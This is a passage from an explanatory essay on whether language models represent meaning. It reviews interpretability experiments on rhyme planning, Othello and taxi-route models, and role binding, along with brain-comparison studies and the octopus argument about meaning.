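These results show how the model succeeds on very regular stories with two characters and two drinks. They don't show how often it succeeds on other stories, or whether it uses the same mechanism for a novel in which a character changes her mind. The marks also depend on order in the text, so they record the text as well as the scene. Still, they connect a person, a container and a drink in a way that controls the answer, and a situation model has to contain relations of this kind.

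### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Most of these experiments involve questions, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, included an experiment on the model's own writing. Given a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit".

The researchers found activity corresponding to "rabbit" and to "habit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, so the model didn't write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green" and no longer rhymed.

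A model that generates one token at a time can therefore prepare for a word several tokens ahead. This is evidence against the idea that each word depends only on what usually follows the last few words, but it is not direct evidence of a situation model. Planning a rhyming couplet requires a stock of rhymes, but not a record of where the rabbit is. The same methods could show whether a model writing about Tom's box has selected "nothing" before he lifts the lid, and whether that selection depends on a record of the key.

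### Good predictions from a bad map

Games and maps make it easier to check whether a model keeps a complete internal record of a situation, because researchers know the exact state of the world at every step. Researchers trained a small transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs and turn over each other's pieces. The model was never given the board or the rules, yet probes could read the position of the discs from its activations. When the researchers changed this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the changed board, even when no real game could reach that position. Later work found that a linear probe does well if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of black or white. A probe can therefore fail because it uses the wrong categories, even when the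 model represents the information.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found the opposite in other domains. In 2024 they studied transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys through New York. The models almost always proposed a legal next turn, but the street map implied by their predictions was incoherent, with streets that don't exist and couldn't fit into the city. The models also did worse when the researchers forced them to take detours. In 2025 the group trained a transformer that predicted the paths of planets well. When they trained it further to predict the forces between the bodies, it didn't recover Newton's law of gravity.

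The taxi models are a serious problem for Sutskever's argument that good prediction requires understanding of whatever produced the text. A model can predict nearly every step of an ordinary journey from many local rules that don't form a single map. The detours exposed this by taking the models off familiar routes, and changes to a story can do the same to a language model. A model that handles ordinary scenes well may have records of boxes, people and beliefs that conflict once a story combines them in an unusual way. In OLMo 2, the records of who moved the wine conflicted with the records of who thinks what about it.

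The Othello result still shows that training on sequences alone can produce an accurate record of a hidden state, though the taxi models show that it doesn't always. Othello has 64 squares and strict rules, and every move depends on the whole board, while a story has no fixed list of facts, and most of its words depend on only a few of them. So we can't assume from either result what a language model does with a novel.

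### Who did what to whom

"The lawyer saved the author" and "The author was saved by the lawyer" describe the same event. "The author saved the lawyer" uses the same words as the first sentence but reverses who saved whom. A system that represents events should treat the first two sentences as more alike than the first and third. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, tested this with 94 sets of sentences on BERT, GPT-2, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Persimmon. They compared the vectors at the token that summarizes each sentence, such as the final full stop.

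In all four models, the sentences with opposite meanings had more similar vectors than the sentences with the same meaning. Human raters judged the sentences with the same meaning more similar. However, this test shows only whether a difference in grammar or a difference in meaning changes the vector more. A vector could represent both, even if grammar affects it more.

In a second experiment, the researchers therefore trained classifiers to find any trace of who did what to whom. They used 1,200 sentences with 12 structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man", and tested each classifier on structures it had not been trained on. Most classifiers got less than 60% right, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was higher for the best layer, which was in GPT-2, but it varied greatly from one structure to another.

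Attention weights were more informative. Using those from a single head in BERT, a classifier could tell whether two sentences had the same roles 79% of the time, almost regardless of how much their grammar differed. In that head, the verb gave more weight to whoever performed the action than to whoever it was done to. BERT had learned to pick out the doer across many kinds of sentence, though this information had little influence on its summary of the sentence. Denning and colleagues didn't intervene on the head, so they can't say whether BERT uses this information. The four models they tested are all small or old, and they deliberately excluded models with further training on human preferences.

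### Comparing models with brains

*Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026) addresses a similar question about the human brain. Thirty people read 108 sentences in a brain scanner. The sentences formed six groups, each built from mostly the same words. In one group, for example, a cameraman brings equipment to a director, or the director brings the cameraman to the equipment. For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured the similarity between the patterns of brain activity and the similarity between a model's vectors, then correlated the two sets of similarities.

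Over all pairs, every method had a positive correlation, since sentences about different things are easy to tell apart by their words. The informative pairs come from the same group:

| Method of representing a sentence | Correlation with brain activity in language areas |
|---|---|
| Average of its word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 |
| Graph of how its parts are related | 0.047 |
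| Separate word vectors for each role (doer, object and so on) | 0.070 |

A negative correlation means that the pairs a method rates as similar tended to produce different brain responses in readers. The transformers did better than an unordered bag of words but worse than the two methods that mark roles explicitly.

Fodor and colleagues' results don't show that language models lack information about who did what to whom, and they say so outright. When they asked GPT-4 to rate how similar two sentences were, its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with people's for pairs from the same group, higher than any other method's. The most successful method in the table also relied on GPT-4 to label the role of each word, so GPT-4 must have some way of working out those roles.

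Most of the transformers in the average were designed to summarise a sentence in one vector, and none was a recent chatbot. As BERT's attention head shows, a single vector can understate what the rest of a network computes. All the correlations are small and, puzzlingly, people's ratings of how similar the sentences were had a correlation close to zero with the brain activity. The researchers suggest that the two tasks drew attention to different things, and that comparing so many similar pairs may have affected the ratings. But if human judgments of meaning don't match this measure of brain activity, a model's failure to match it is weak evidence about whether the model represents meaning.

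Whether a model resembles the brain is also a separate question from whether it has a semantic representation, because a model could represent the same meanings as people but organise them differently. The study is evidence that these models organise sentence meaning differently from people, and a reason not to infer human-like processing from human-like output. It does not show whether the models meet the three requirements, because the researchers did not test what information any model used.

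### Can a model write well and read badly?

Lake and Murphy observed that GPT-3 wrote good stories but had poor reading comprehension. Brain damage can leave people able to write but unable to read, even what they have just written, or able to read but unable to write. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) looked for a comparable separation between reading and writing in small language models.

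A model has one table of numbers that turns each incoming token into a vector, and another that turns the final vector into scores for the next token. Some models use the same table for both. In Pythia models, which learn the two separately, Saldaña Ulloa measured a similarity between the tables of 0.23 to 0.35, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 means identical. This is well above the level for unrelated tables. However, the tables are at the network's input and output, so we can learn little from their similarity about what happens to a story in between, and Saldaña Ulloa makes no claim about understanding.

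Saldaña Ulloa planned to test whether comprehension and production fail together, but withdrew the test because the two scores weren't independent. Suppose a model passes the comprehension test if it gives the right word, "nothing", a higher probability than a particular wrong word, "key", and passes the production test if it writes "nothing" when the software always picks the most probable token. A model that writes "nothing" must have given it a higher probability than every other token, including "key", so any model that passes the production test also passes the comprehension test.

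This result applies when both scores come from the same point in the same text. GPT-3's stories and exam answers came from different texts, so the gap that Lake and Murphy described was possible. But when two of a model's probabilities come from the same set of predictions, they may agree because of arithmetic alone, so their agreement may not confirm that the model understands.

### The octopus and the bear

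So far "semantic" has been used in its weak sense, for a record of the situation a text describes. A well-known argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, from their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*, concerns the strong sense. They imagine two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

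The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, it can send back congratulations because B has responded to such news that way before. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself with them. The octopus doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to, so it can't work out a useful answer. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning.

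The story combines a prediction with a point about what meaning is. The prediction is that a system trained on text will fail in new situations. GPT-2 did fail when Bender and Koller gave it the request about the bear, but current models give sensible advice in such cases. That counts against the prediction as a claim about models in general, though current models were trained on much more text than two islanders could exchange, including a lot about bears.

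Studies of model internals are also evidence against a broad reading of the conclusion. Li and colleagues presented their work as a response to arguments like this one, and claimed that models learn meaning "in this narrow sense". Training on form produced records that a probe could read and that affected what the model wrote. But an octopus could also have such records, and keep track of Mara's key without knowing what a drawer is. The experiments on boxes, drinks and beakers therefore don't refute the argument about meaning in the strong sense.

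Lake and Murphy's five requirements for word meaning also concern the strong sense, and models are in a different position on each:

- **Describing a scene in view, or understanding a description of it.** A model with only text has no scene in view. Models that also take images can attempt this, and researchers can test whether the same internal features respond to a picture of a key and to the word.
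- **Choosing words to suit one's goals and beliefs.** The rhyming experiment shows a model choosing words to reach a planned ending. Lake and Murphy had in mind a speaker who wants something, such as help with a bear.
- **Following instructions.** Chatbots do this in text, and models that operate software also act on what they are told. Fetching a key from a drawer requires more.
- **Understanding new combinations of words.** An apartment dog is probably small and lives in an apartment, which no rule for joining two nouns will reveal. A text-only model can take this test.
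- **Changing one's beliefs on hearing something new.** Models do this within a context window, as when a text swaps the contents of two boxes.

Lake and Murphy complained that a model built from patterns in text lacks the concepts behind all five. Passing one test doesn't answer this complaint, because a system might use a separate trick for each. The evidence would be stronger if one internal representation of "key" supported several of them, and if changing it changed the model's performance on all of them together.

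### Is there one thing called understanding?

Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson replied to such critics in a 2021 paper, *The Singleton Fallacy*. The title refers to the assumption that language, meaning and understanding are each a single thing, which a system either has or lacks. They argue that there are many kinds of each, and that language models acquire a structural kind of understanding, a grasp of how expressions relate to one another. This structure can extend to images and sounds as well as words. They see no theoretical reason to deny that it is real understanding.

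Their point fits well with the evidence from model internals, which repeatedly shows partial abilities. A model can find an object without keeping a map of the scene, or identify who did something without giving that fact much weight in its summary of the sentence. But the existence of many kinds of understanding doesn't show that the structural kind is enough for any particular purpose. Someone who wants a robot to fetch a key, for example, has good reason to want more than structural understanding.

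*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of understanding and connects each to something researchers can find in a network. Conceptual understanding means that a model has an internal feature that links the different appearances of one thing. The heads that carried the meaning of "child" from Spanish to Chinese suggest something of this kind. State-of-the-world understanding means that the model connects such features to represent facts and tracks how those facts change. Principled understanding means that it has found a compact procedure that connects many facts, so it no longer has to memorise each one.

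Beckmann and Queloz argue that such findings make it increasingly untenable to describe models as mere imitators. The case is fairly strong for concepts but more mixed for states of the world. Models correctly identify the contents of swapped boxes, and researchers can trace how. But Tang and colleagues found that the models they studied don't keep a running record, and that when an object is removed from one box, the models may treat it as missing from every box. Whether putting the facts together on demand counts as keeping track of the world depends on how "keeping track" is defined. Beckmann and Queloz make it easier to see which experiment bears on which claim, even for readers who would not call any of the three kinds "understanding".

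Experiments can settle much of this dispute. They can show whether a model represents the key's location, whether it uses that information when it writes about Tom, whether an incorrect representation leads to a wrong ending, and how much of the scene the model represents. They can also show whether a model trained on images or on handling objects represents "key" differently from one trained only on text, and whether the difference helps it with any task.

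No experiment can decide whether a record without any link to perception or action should be called semantic. Bender and Koller define meaning by its relation to what speakers intend, so they could accept every result about boxes and still disagree with Sahlgren and Carlsson about whether the record is semantic. The disagreement would be partly empirical again if both sides agreed in advance on something the octopus could never do, however much text it received. Bender and Koller meant the bear to be such a case, but text-trained models now give useful answers about bears.
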